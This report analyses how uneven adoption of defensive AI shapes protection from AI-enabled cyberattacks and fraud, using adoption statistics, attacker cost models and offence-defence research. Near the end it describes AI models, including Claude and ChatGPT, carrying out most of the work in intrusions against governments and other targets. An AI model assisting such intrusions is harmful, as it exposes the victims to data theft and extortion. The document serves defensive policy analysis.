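# How Uneven Adoption of AI Shapes Who Is Protected from AI-Enabled Harms

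## What does it mean to say that adoption decides who is protected?

Artificial intelligence (AI) makes some harms easier to inflict, especially break-ins to computer systems, fraud and impersonation. It also gives the people and organisations at risk new defences, such as tools that search a company's software for flaws before a criminal finds them. People who study these harms disagree about what decides who benefits from these defences. One answer is that people's safety from AI-enabled harm depends largely on adoption, meaning how widely defensive uses of AI have spread, and not only on who can use the strongest models.

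Suppose a large bank and a rural hospital run the same remote-access software, and an attacker uses AI to find a flaw in it. The attacker can target either one with about the same effort. The bank's security team already scans its systems with an AI tool, so it finds the flaw on Tuesday and fixes it by the weekend. The hospital may have a licence for the same tool, but its two IT staff spend the week keeping patient records online. The affected server also supports an imaging machine that the doctors don't want switched off, so the flaw is still there a month later.

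The case is invented, but the hospital's situation is realistic. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) reports that American health care organisations notified the federal government of a record 804 large data breaches in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people, and that the FBI ranked the sector as the top target for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Small and rural providers are among the country's most vulnerable operators of critical infrastructure, according to *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026). Banks have an advantage. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that hospitals and utilities have to compete for scarce security staff with better-funded employers such as the financial sector.

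### From a model to a safer hospital

Access means being permitted and able to use an AI model or tool. Adoption means using it regularly in one's work or life, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. An organisation's defensive posture is how well it can prevent, detect, withstand and recover from an attack, with or without AI. The bank and the hospital both had access to AI, but only the bank had adopted it. The bank's posture would probably be better than the hospital's even if AI did not exist, which is one reason it is hard to test the claim that adoption decides who is protected.

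Between the existence of a capable model and anyone's safety lie several steps, and each can fail separately:

1. **Access.** The developer has to let the hospital use the model, and the hospital has to be able to pay for it.
2. **A usable tool.** Somebody has to turn the model into a product that works on a hospital's network, with its old machines and its privacy rules.
3. **Regular use.** Staff have to run the tool week after week. A single trial finds the flaws that existed on the day of the trial.
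4. **Action on the findings.** Usually this means installing a patch, a software change that removes a flaw and protects only those who install it. Staff must test patches first, because a bad one can stop the systems it was meant to protect.
5. **Less harm.** The closed flaw has to be one that an attacker would have used. If the attacker has a stolen password instead, the work on the flaw makes no difference that day.

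A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why it matters at which step organisations drop out. Suppose 60% of organisations have access to a usable tool, half of those adopt it, and half of the adopters have the capacity to act on what it finds. Assuming that everyone who acts on the findings is safer as a result, the protected share is the product of the three rates, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%.

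| Change | Have access | Adopt, of those with access | Can act, of those who adopt | Gain protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Everyone gets access | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Everyone with access adopts | 60% | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| Every adopter can act | 60% | 50% | 100% | 30% |

Universal access still leaves three-quarters of organisations without protection. Enabling every adopter to act protects more organisations without adding any users. Raising a rate to 100% multiplies the share protected by one over that rate, so raising the lowest rate helps most. If access starts at 20% instead, the ranking reverses. Protection begins at 5%, and universal access raises it to 25%, while enabling every adopter to act raises it only to 10%. Whether adoption "decides" who is protected therefore depends on which stage has the lowest rate, and that can differ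 between hospitals and banks or from one year to the next.

The table also overstates what universal access would achieve, because it assumes that organisations which gain access late behave like those which had it early. If only a quarter of the newcomers adopt, and only a fifth of those can act, the extra 40% of organisations add two percentage points and the total reaches 17%, not 25%. Cost, however, favours widening access. A developer can do that by changing a policy or price, while giving every adopter the capacity to act means finding staff and money in thousands of separate places. So the stage with the most room for improvement need not be the best place to spend the next dollar. The calculation also leaves out people who are protected by somebody else's defences, and there may be a great many of them.

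### Where the claim comes from

Much of the reasoning comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which describes harm from AI as a causal chain. A developer builds a capability, users gain access to it, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most AI safety policy works on the early part of the chain, by changing what companies build or who they let use it. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this gets harder over time. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards built into models also fail or get removed, and restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Societies should therefore also adapt, which the paper defines as reducing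 the expected harm from a capability while taking its spread as given.

They sort adaptive measures by the point at which each one interrupts the harm, and illustrate them with a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to a particular employee:

- **Avoid.** Make the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can make it difficult for outsiders to collect its employees' names and contact details, and the state can threaten credible punishment.
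- **Defend.** Accept that the emails will come, and stop them from succeeding. Staff get training, software flags suspicious messages, and only a few people can open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy.** Accept that the criminal got in, and limit what follows. The company might have planted false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen.

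A pilot in South Carolina's rural hospitals combines defence and remedy. The White House's cyber office launched the six-month pilot, Project Lifeline 250, in October 2026, with firms including Microsoft and Cisco providing free services. Starks reports that the plan includes replacing high-risk old devices, which is defence, and supplying physical backup equipment so that a hospital can keep treating patients after an attack, which is remedy.

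Very little on either list needs AI, which limits how much the 2024 paper supports the adoption claim. One of Bernardi and colleagues' nine recommendations is that governments push AI companies to build defensive systems and give people access to them. They also expect some advantage from using frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) for defence before equally capable systems are widely available. But their main thesis is the broader one that protection has to come largely from what society does after a capability has spread. They offer a framework for thinking about this, but no data on which measures work. They come closest to addressing who gets left out when they remark that carrying out measures successfully depends on each organisation's technical, financial and institutional capacity, all of which the rural hospital is short of.

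The other main source, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), is an essay about the economy. It distinguishes between AI methods (such as large language models), applications (the products built on those methods) and adoption (the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product). Each moves at its own speed, and adoption tends to be slow because people have to change how they work. In the essay's historical example, factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

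In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor summarize their argument as "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added its "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, even though every paying user had access. Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" to mean the spread of actual use, which is the sense the adoption claim needs, whereas Bernardi and colleagues use it for the moment when a capability becomes available, which is closer to access.

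Slow adoption of AI is reassuring for jobs because it gives workers and firms time to adjust, but it is much less reassuring for security. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, concede that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital, unlike a criminal, has to take a new model through procurement and consider the risk to patients before using it. Kapoor and Narayanan are still fairly optimistic, because defenders adopted earlier tools of this kind. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years, and they became mainly defensive tools because defenders could use them too and had deeper access to their own systems. That history is encouraging for organisations that used the tools, but Kapoor and Narayanan also list schools, hospitals,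 power grids and small government agencies as under-defended and at real risk.

### Rival views

Some hold that access to the strongest models matters most. If the best model finds flaws that ordinary ones miss, a diligent hospital with last year's model remains exposed to an attacker with this year's. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* objects on these grounds to reserving frontier models for selected organisations. It argues that attackers get hold of capable models anyway, while the defenders left off the list cannot scan their own code. Supporters call the practice differential access and want the delay in wider release to favour defenders. The disagreement depends on how much better the restricted models are than those anyone can buy. In Axios's *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), Phil Venables, formerly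 head of security at Google Cloud, says that most companies could already find plenty of flaws with cheaper models. The same article reports that, of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a very widely used piece of open-source software, the security firm Aisle found six with its own mix of models and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview found one. One batch of flaws in one heavily inspected program proves little about the models in general, but it does suggest that skilled people, whom a rural hospital also lacks, can beat a better model using weaker ones.

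Another objection is that shared defences make a user's own adoption unimportant. When a software maker uses AI to find and fix a flaw, every customer can get the fix, including those who have never used an AI tool. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in remarks prepared for November 2026 that big technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He also said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on, had received patches for more than a thousand flaws in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On this view, the adoption that matters happens at a few dozen suppliers, and a hospital protects itself best by buying from good ones. The argument is strongest for services that the supplier runs and updates itself,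 such as cloud email, and weaker where someone at the hospital must install the fix.

Some people think AI is a distraction from basic security measures such as controlling who can log in, replacing obsolete machines and installing patches on time. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. If attackers are exploiting old weaknesses faster, the defence is to fix those weaknesses, which a hospital can do without AI. Morgan Adamski of PwC, a consultancy that sells advice on these fundamentals, told Axios that companies should concentrate on them whether or not they have access to advanced models. The NCSC still warns in its December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*,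 that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

The basic-security view is the hardest of these to separate from the adoption claim, because an AI scanner produces a list of things to fix, and fixing them is basic security. An organisation that cannot patch gains little from a longer list. The two views differ on how to spend money. Someone who believes the adoption claim would give the hospital both a scanner and a person to deal with its findings, while someone who believes in basics first would hire the person and delay the scanner. Choosing between them requires evidence on whether organisations that use AI for defence suffer less harm than similar organisations that don't. Finding similar organisations is difficult, since well-run security teams tend to adopt new tools early.

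### The harms in question

The claim concerns harms that one party deliberately inflicts on another using AI: breaking into computers, fraud, and deception with fake voices, faces or messages. It applies poorly to job losses or biased decisions, which often involve no attacker to defend against.

Most of the evidence comes from computer intrusion, partly because so much of it can be counted. Software makers publish the flaws they fix, hospitals have to report large breaches, and AI developers have run programmes that gave some defenders a model before others. Attackers and defenders also use much the same tools. A program that finds flaws helps whoever runs it, so who gets hurt clearly depends partly on who adopted it and when. The overall effect is still hard to determine. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. *The Impact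 of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways in which AI might affect this balance or the character of cyber conflict, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about who gains.

It is uncertain how far adoption decides which individuals are protected from fraud and deception. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that people with little technical knowledge, a language barrier or a poor internet connection may be unable to use AI defensively, and so may be less able to counter its malicious use on social media. That is plausible, but they offer it as part of a classification of risk factors, not as a finding. There is also reason to doubt that access to AI protects a person in the same way it protects a bank. A bank can search its own network for flaws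 before an attack, but someone about to receive a call in a relative's cloned voice has nothing comparable to search. The phone company, or the bank asked to send the money, may have the most useful defence.

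## Who uses AI, and who uses it for defence?

In 2025, 26.7% of large firms in mostly rich countries used AI to protect their computer systems, compared with 9.6% of medium-sized firms and 3.7% of small ones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which pools its member countries' statistics, released these figures in October 2026. In *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity*, Nordqvist (2026) puts the share for all firms at 5.3% and warns that the figures describe reported use, not the protection achieved. In *As business turns to AI for cybersecurity, individuals expand privacy protection*, Gibson (2026) says the uses counted include machine-learning systems that detect or prevent attacks and AI-based checks on who is logging in.

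OECD statistics of this kind class firms with 10 to 49 employees as small, 50 to 249 as medium and 250 or more as large. They leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, such as a dental practice with six staff. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve.

A firm can lack defensive AI because it uses no AI, or because it uses AI only for other things. To distinguish these cases, the table below compares the security figures with general adoption in the same year. Most of the general figures come from a January 2026 release by the OECD (2026), and the one for medium-sized firms comes from *SME AI adoption gap widens*, a briefing by the International Council for Small Business (ICSB). The last column divides one published figure by the other, and is approximate because the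 two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same countries.

| Firm size | Use any AI | Use AI for security | Security users as a share of AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 52.0% | 26.7% | 51% |
| Medium | 29.5% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Small | 17.4% | 3.7% | 21% |
| All | 20.2% | 5.3% | 26% |

Large firms are three times as likely as small ones to use AI. Among firms that use AI, large ones are also 2.4 times as likely to use it for security, and together these two differences produce the sevenfold gap in defensive use. If small firms adopted AI at the same rate as large ones but used it for the same purposes as now, their defensive use would rise from 3.7% to about 11%, still less than half the figure for large firms. A policy that only encourages small businesses to use AI would therefore leave most of the gap in place.

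General adoption has also become a less reliable indicator of how many firms use AI for defence. Gibson reports that the share of firms using AI for security, 5.3% in 2025, was 23.2% higher than in 2024 and 68.6% higher than in 2023, which implies about 4.3% in 2024 and 3.1% in 2023. Use of AI for any purpose grew faster, from 8.7% of firms in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. The share of AI-using firms that used it for security therefore fell from roughly 36% to 30% and then to 26%. The OECD suggests that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot may have contributed to the overall increase. A firm that uses a chatbot just to write marketing copy counts as an adopter but is no better defended.

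The use of AI for security varies almost as much by industry as by firm size. In 2025, 18.1% of firms in information and communication used it, compared with 8.9% in professional and scientific services and 2.1% in accommodation and food. Some of this probably reflects need, since a café has less to steal and fewer systems to monitor than a software company. But in a study of firms in 15 OECD countries, *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) found that sector did not explain larger firms' greater use of advanced technologies, including AI. Education, computing skills and a firm's existing digital systems were critical to adoption, and a small firm is likely to be short of the last two.

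### Adoption for any purpose

The latest American figures show a smaller gap between large and small firms. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI. The share was 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and between 21% and 24% in every smaller group. Firms with one to four employees, at 23.3%, were slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen. Firm age may be part of the reason, since Allen cites research which finds that young firms, many of them small, make active use of AI.

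The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in early May at 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to the health care sector, tabulates the Census figures up to 1 November 2026 and finds that 25.3% of health care and social assistance businesses use AI, against 25.0% of all businesses. Within the sector, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. The health care figure covers AI use for any purpose, so a rural hospital where one doctor dictates notes to an AI program would count as a user even if nobody there had ever used AI to scan the network.

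Among individuals, the largest differences are between the young and the old. The OECD's Digital Economy and Society Outlook 2026 found that 37% of people in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025 (Gibson, 2026, *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*). The share was 68% among those aged 16 to 24 and 14% among those aged 55 to 74. The gaps by education and by income were each around 21 percentage points, and the gap by gender was only 4.2, according to the OECD's January release. Three-quarters of students used these tools, as did 41.1% of people in work and 12.5% of retired and other inactive people.

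Lack of an internet connection explains little of the age gap, because 87% of people aged 55 to 74 were online in 2025, up from 58% ten years earlier. Among older adults, 43% saw no need for AI, while 12% cited a lack of skills and 9% a lack of awareness. People who gave these reasons for not wanting a chatbot might still want help with a suspicious phone call. None of the OECD's figures for individuals counts people who use AI to protect themselves.

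Its closest data on defensive use covers ordinary privacy measures, which don't require AI. Gibson's article on security reports that 68.1% of highly educated people refused to let companies use their personal data for advertising, compared with 39.5% of people with little education. Yet the two groups were about equally likely to avoid generative AI mainly because of privacy, security or safety concerns (3.9% and 3.5%). The less educated group uses both AI and older precautions less, so a comparison of AI users with non-users would partly reflect how carefully each group manages its data anyway.

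### Between countries

In the European Union, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Several national statistics offices have since published figures for 2026, which show how quickly these numbers go out of date. Germany's share rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points to 55%. Latvia's share rose by 6.3 points to 18.5%, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

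Firm size can matter more than country for AI adoption. In Latvia, 62.9% of large firms use AI, which is above the average for all Finnish firms, but only 15.3% of small Latvian firms do. Part of the difference between the two countries may come from the technology firms had before AI. Calvino and colleagues find that advanced technologies tend to build on more basic ones, and 85% of Finnish firms use cloud services, whereas half of Latvian firms pay for them. A small firm that still keeps everything on an office computer has more to change before it can use most AI security products.

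Microsoft is the usual source of data on AI use outside Europe and the OECD. Its AI diffusion report for the first quarter of 2026 estimated that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft starts with anonymised records of activity on its own products, then adjusts for the devices and operating systems it can't observe, for how many people in each country are online, and for population. Using these records avoids the problem of people misremembering what they used. However, the adjustments matter most where people go online mainly by phone, because Microsoft observes few phones directly. This is the case in many poorer countries, so the estimates are probably least reliable where they are lowest. They also measure consumers' use of AI, and a country's hospitals and banks could use it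 much more or much less than its citizens do.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the share of US businesses that use AI range from about a fifth to more than half, and the figure is nearly nine in ten in a worldwide survey of people at companies. Benaich (2026) argues in *AI adoption in 2026*, an investor's comparison of the main measures, that they describe different populations and cannot be averaged into a single rate. The table adds several other estimates to his, including one from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that counts the same firms in two ways.

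| Who is counted | What counts as adoption | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once (Census) | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | End of 2025 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employees (Census) | As above | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US workers | Any use of generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| US firms, weighted by employees (executives answering) | The firm has adopted AI | Nov 2025 | 78% |
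| US customers of Ramp, a payments company | A payment for an AI product that month | Sept 2026 | 55.9% |
| Respondents to McKinsey's survey in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Weighting by employees matters because, by Allen's figures, the 0.9% of American firms with at least 250 employees employ 56.2% of the workforce. Counting each firm once shows how many organisations have AI, while weighting by employees shows how many people work at one that does. Allen thinks differences in who gets surveyed and counted are probably the main reason the Census figure is so far below the executives' 78%. But in the working paper, weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. Most of the rest must come from other differences, such as how the questions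 are worded, who answers them, or how much use a respondent thinks is worth reporting.

Survey wording alone can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes that September. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 the figure was around 30%. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The overall rate barely changed, from 24.6% to 24.2%. The health care rate fell by three percentage points, but it had fallen by the same amount in February with no change in wording, so the drop may be noise.

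Payment records have different weaknesses. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich explains that the index behind this figure covers Ramp's own transaction sample, which may not resemble businesses in general. The index also misses free tools and counts unused subscriptions.

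European surveys disagree similarly. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports a figure for small and mid-sized companies about double Eurostat's 20% for 2025. The newer figure also includes algorithmic management, meaning software that directs or monitors workers. An OECD survey found an even higher share, with 61% of small and medium-sized businesses using AI, but this can include very limited use, as the title of Inc. Arabia's *61 percent of SMEs use AI but 76 percent remain early-stage adopters* indicates.

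The difference between any use and regular use matters most for defence, because running a scanner once gives only brief protection. In the workers' survey, 41% had used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Surveys of firms can also miss employees' unauthorised use of AI, although Allen doubts that this still explains much of the disagreement.

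AI built into other products could distort the security figures in particular. Many email services and antivirus programs use machine learning to pick out malicious messages and files, which fits the OECD's description of AI for security. But the owner of a twenty-person plumbing firm who pays for ordinary business email may not know it is there, and would answer no. A large firm is more likely to have a security manager who chose the product and knows how it works. If many small firms answer no for this reason, the true share with some AI protection is higher than 3.7%, perhaps much higher, and the sevenfold gap partly reflects what people know about their own software. It is hard to tell how much, because it is hard to survey people about something they don't know they have. The plumbing firm's protection depends more on its email provider's choices than on its own, so 3.7% may still be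 a fair estimate of how many small firms have deliberately adopted AI for defence.

### Are the gaps closing?

Whether the gap in AI use between small and large firms is widening depends on how it is measured. ICSB compares the two groups across OECD countries between 2023 and 2025. The share of small firms using AI rose from 7% to 17.5%, and the share of large firms rose from 30.4% to 52.1%. The gap widened from 23.4 to 34.6 percentage points, but the ratio fell. Large firms were 4.3 times as likely as small firms to use AI in 2023 and 3.0 times as likely in 2025. Adoption grew proportionally faster among small firms, which started from a much lower base, while large firms added about twice as many adopters per hundred firms.

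The gap between countries has also widened in percentage points but not as a ratio. Finland led Latvia by about 26 points in 2025 and by 36.5 points a year later, while the ratio between their adoption rates fell slightly, from 3.1 to 3.0.

Firms that have not adopted AI matter at least as much for protection as those that have, because an attacker would find them without the defence. In 2023, 93% of small firms and 69.6% of large ones used no AI, so small firms were 1.3 times as likely to be without it. By 2025 the shares were 82.5% and 47.9%, and small firms were 1.7 times as likely. Small firms therefore fell further behind by this measure, even though the ratio of adopters shows them catching up over the same period. The ratio of non-adopters is closer to the adoption claim. Figures for defensive use would make it a better test, but the reported growth of AI in security is not broken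 down by firm size.

If small firms keep adopting AI, the percentage-point gap must eventually close because large firms' adoption can't exceed 100%, but that could take some time. The OECD's Outlook projects that by 2030 large firms' use of AI could still be nearly 80% higher than the average for all firms, unless smaller ones get targeted support. That ratio would be smaller than in 2025, when large firms were 2.6 times as likely as the average firm to use AI. But if the average reached 50% by 2030, about 90% of large firms would use AI, and the gap would have grown from 32 percentage points in 2025 to 40.

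## Do cheaper attacks fall hardest on weakly defended organisations?

Many organisations with poor security have never suffered a serious attack. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that this is mostly because skilled attackers have been scarce, and that AI is ending that scarcity. They call organisations "trailing-edge" if they invest little in security, run old systems and are slow to apply fixes. Such organisations are common. In the 2025 British government figures that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

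Large organisations can also be weakly defended. Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, had a security chief and regular audits. One audit found eight deficiencies in how Equifax installed patches, but the company failed to act on the recommendations. In 2017 attackers got in through an old application that staff had overlooked and took records on about 148 million people. Figures by firm size, including those on defensive AI, are therefore only a rough guide to who is weakly defended.

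### Why weak organisations used to escape

Before AI, people had to do most of the work in an attack. They chose the target, found a way in, moved around an unfamiliar network and worked out what was worth stealing. Murphy and Stone infer that too few people could do this from the fact that there were far more vulnerable companies than attacks. They have no direct count of capable attackers, but they cite research showing that the Conti ransomware gang had vacancies for people with considerable training, which suggests that a lack of staff limited how much the gang could do.

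Legitimate software jobs drew many people with the right skills away from crime, and fear of prison probably deterred others. Investigators could often trace an attack from the attackers' habits, such as the code they reused or the hours they worked. Some governments also restrained their own hackers to avoid diplomatic trouble. A company that nobody had attacked saw little reason to spend more on security, and its customers would bear much of the cost of a breach anyway.

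AI weakens each of these limits. One criminal can supervise many AI agents at once, which is especially useful when a large batch of stolen passwords goes on sale. People with little training can attempt attacks they could not have carried out alone. Attackers become harder to trace because an AI agent can write new code for each attack and work around the clock. Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods eventually, but think attackers will benefit first.

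Obscure organisations also become easier to find. Existing tools can scan every IPv4 internet address within minutes, and AI can then probe the machines that respond for flawed software. The scan covers clinics that no criminal has heard of as well as famous banks.

In 2025, the argument depended on the assumptions that AI would keep improving and that criminals would get access to models that would help them. The second assumption now looks correct. Martin reports that Britain's NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks largely to widely available hacking software, which criminals combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

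### The attacker's calculation

In the simplest version of Murphy and Stone's economic model, an attacker goes ahead when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost of the attempt. The table applies this rule to invented targets, on the assumption that a human-run attack costs $5,000, an automated one costs $200, and both are equally likely to succeed.

| Target | Chance of success | Payoff | Expected return | Worth $5,000? | Worth $200? |
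|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended bank | 0.5% | $4,000,000 | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Weakly defended clinic | 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 | No | Yes |
| The same clinic with better defences | 0.3% | $40,000 | $120 | No | No |
| Weakly defended corner shop | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | No | No |

The bank has a security team because it was always worth attacking. The clinic was easier to break into, but a criminal who spent $5,000 on an attack would have lost $3,000 on average. At $200 per attempt, attacking the same clinic makes an average profit of $1,800. The shop is still safe because it has so little to steal.

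Even imperfect defences can remove the incentive again. The clinic only needs to bring an attack's chance of success below 0.5%, where the expected return equals the $200 cost. But that threshold falls with the price of an attack. If an automated attempt costs $50, the threshold is 0.125%, so defences that were only just good enough at $200 no longer are. At $50, the shop also becomes worth attacking.

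### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, work out what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. Their model concerns "zero days", flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users don't. A system contains *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. Each searches at random, and the defender fixes everything it finds. As long as neither has found all the flaws, the attacker can expect to have this many that still work:

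*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With ten flaws in the system, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws the attacker finds | Still usable if the defender finds as many | Still usable if the defender finds only two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.0 |

When both sides make little effort, their searches rarely turn up the same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds stays unfixed. Extra effort on both sides then helps the attacker. Once each side is finding more than half the flaws, extra effort on both sides helps the defender, because fewer flaws are left to exploit, and none are left if the defender finds them all.

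The last column is closer to the situation Murphy and Stone have in mind. They object that this reasoning assumes the defender recognises the risk and can invest soon enough, when many organisations don't or can't. If the defender's effort stays the same, every improvement in the attacker's tools leaves the defender worse off, and there is no turning point.

The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, although new code keeps adding them. It treats attackers' and defenders' discoveries as independent, but if both sides use similar AI tools, they may well find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

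For a hospital, the model's most important simplification is that it treats everyone with an interest in fixing a flaw as a single defender. It therefore counts a flaw as closed once the software maker has found it, even if the hospital hasn't installed the patch. The model also leaves out attacks on familiar weaknesses, such as those the NCSC saw in autumn 2026.

Organisations tend to spend more after a successful attack, so the defender's effort may not stay fixed for long. Murphy and Stone doubt this will help quickly. If attacks increase across the economy, many organisations will try to hire from the same small pool of security staff at once. Modernising old systems can also take years. Equifax had spent two years on a security plan before its breach and still hadn't met several of the main goals.

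AI could shorten some of this work. Murphy and Stone think a tool that continuously lists a company's machines and software would probably have found the application Equifax overlooked. But they expect such tools to spread slowly, because each company has to fit them to its own network.

### Does automation work on hard targets?

In the attacker's calculation above, an automated attack succeeded as often as a human one. If it succeeded only a tenth as often, the chance of getting into the weakly defended clinic would be 0.5%, and a $200 attack would only break even. Maschmeyer (2026) argues in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an article for the security website Lawfare, that automation somewhat lowers the quality of attacks, and that this matters more against valuable targets.

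Maschmeyer argues that attackers rely on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI is much better at detection than at deception. Automation lets attackers attempt more for the same effort, but it does less to improve their ability to get into a chosen system, do what they came for and avoid notice. Valuable targets usually require more ingenuity to attack, and they tend to have large networks, which give AI detection tools more data. Maschmeyer calls the resulting advantage for defenders an "Automation Gap", and he expects it to widen as the stakes rise.

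Small organisations that can't afford advanced detection get little of this advantage. Common hacking tools that a bank's security team would notice can still work against them. Maschmeyer, who expects AI to favour defence overall, therefore agrees with Murphy and Stone that poorly resourced organisations will suffer most from AI-assisted attacks.

One of Maschmeyer's cases is a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, mostly with publicly available tools, and the group got into only a small number of its targets. He points out that this approach would probably have failed if the group had needed to get into one particular high-value organisation. For a criminal who will take any victim, though, the success rate looks quite good. Even two successes in 30 would be nearly 7%, higher than the 5%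 that made the invented clinic worth attacking.

In another case, a few activists used Claude and ChatGPT to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. They had to guide the models with more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, a different group had stolen more than 15 times as much from the same government without AI. The comparison supports Maschmeyer's view that AI let a wider range of people carry out such a theft but did not make larger thefts possible.

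His prediction about well-defended targets is less certain than the one about weakly defended organisations. It depends on weaknesses in language models that he considers intrinsic, and all his cases date from before April 2026. The other prediction doesn't depend on those weaknesses, because a model that became better at deception would be at least as dangerous to a clinic with nobody monitoring its network.

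### Getting paid and avoiding retaliation

After breaking in, a ransomware gang still has to negotiate with victims, collect the money and hide where it came from. If people still have to do this work, a shortage of negotiators could protect the clinic even after the shortage of intruders has ended. Suppose one victim in five pays the $40,000, an average of $8,000 per victim, and dealing with each victim costs the gang $5,000. A successful break-in is then worth $3,000 on average. With a 5% chance of success, the expected return is $150, so the $200 attack is no longer worthwhile.

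A gang with more break-ins than it can handle would presumably pursue the victims with the most money. Murphy and Stone cite 2012 research by Herley concluding that attackers choose targets where a break-in is likely to be profitable. Cheap attacks could therefore lead to more break-ins everywhere while extortion stays concentrated on richer organisations. Poorer organisations would lose this protection from extortion if AI also took over the negotiating.

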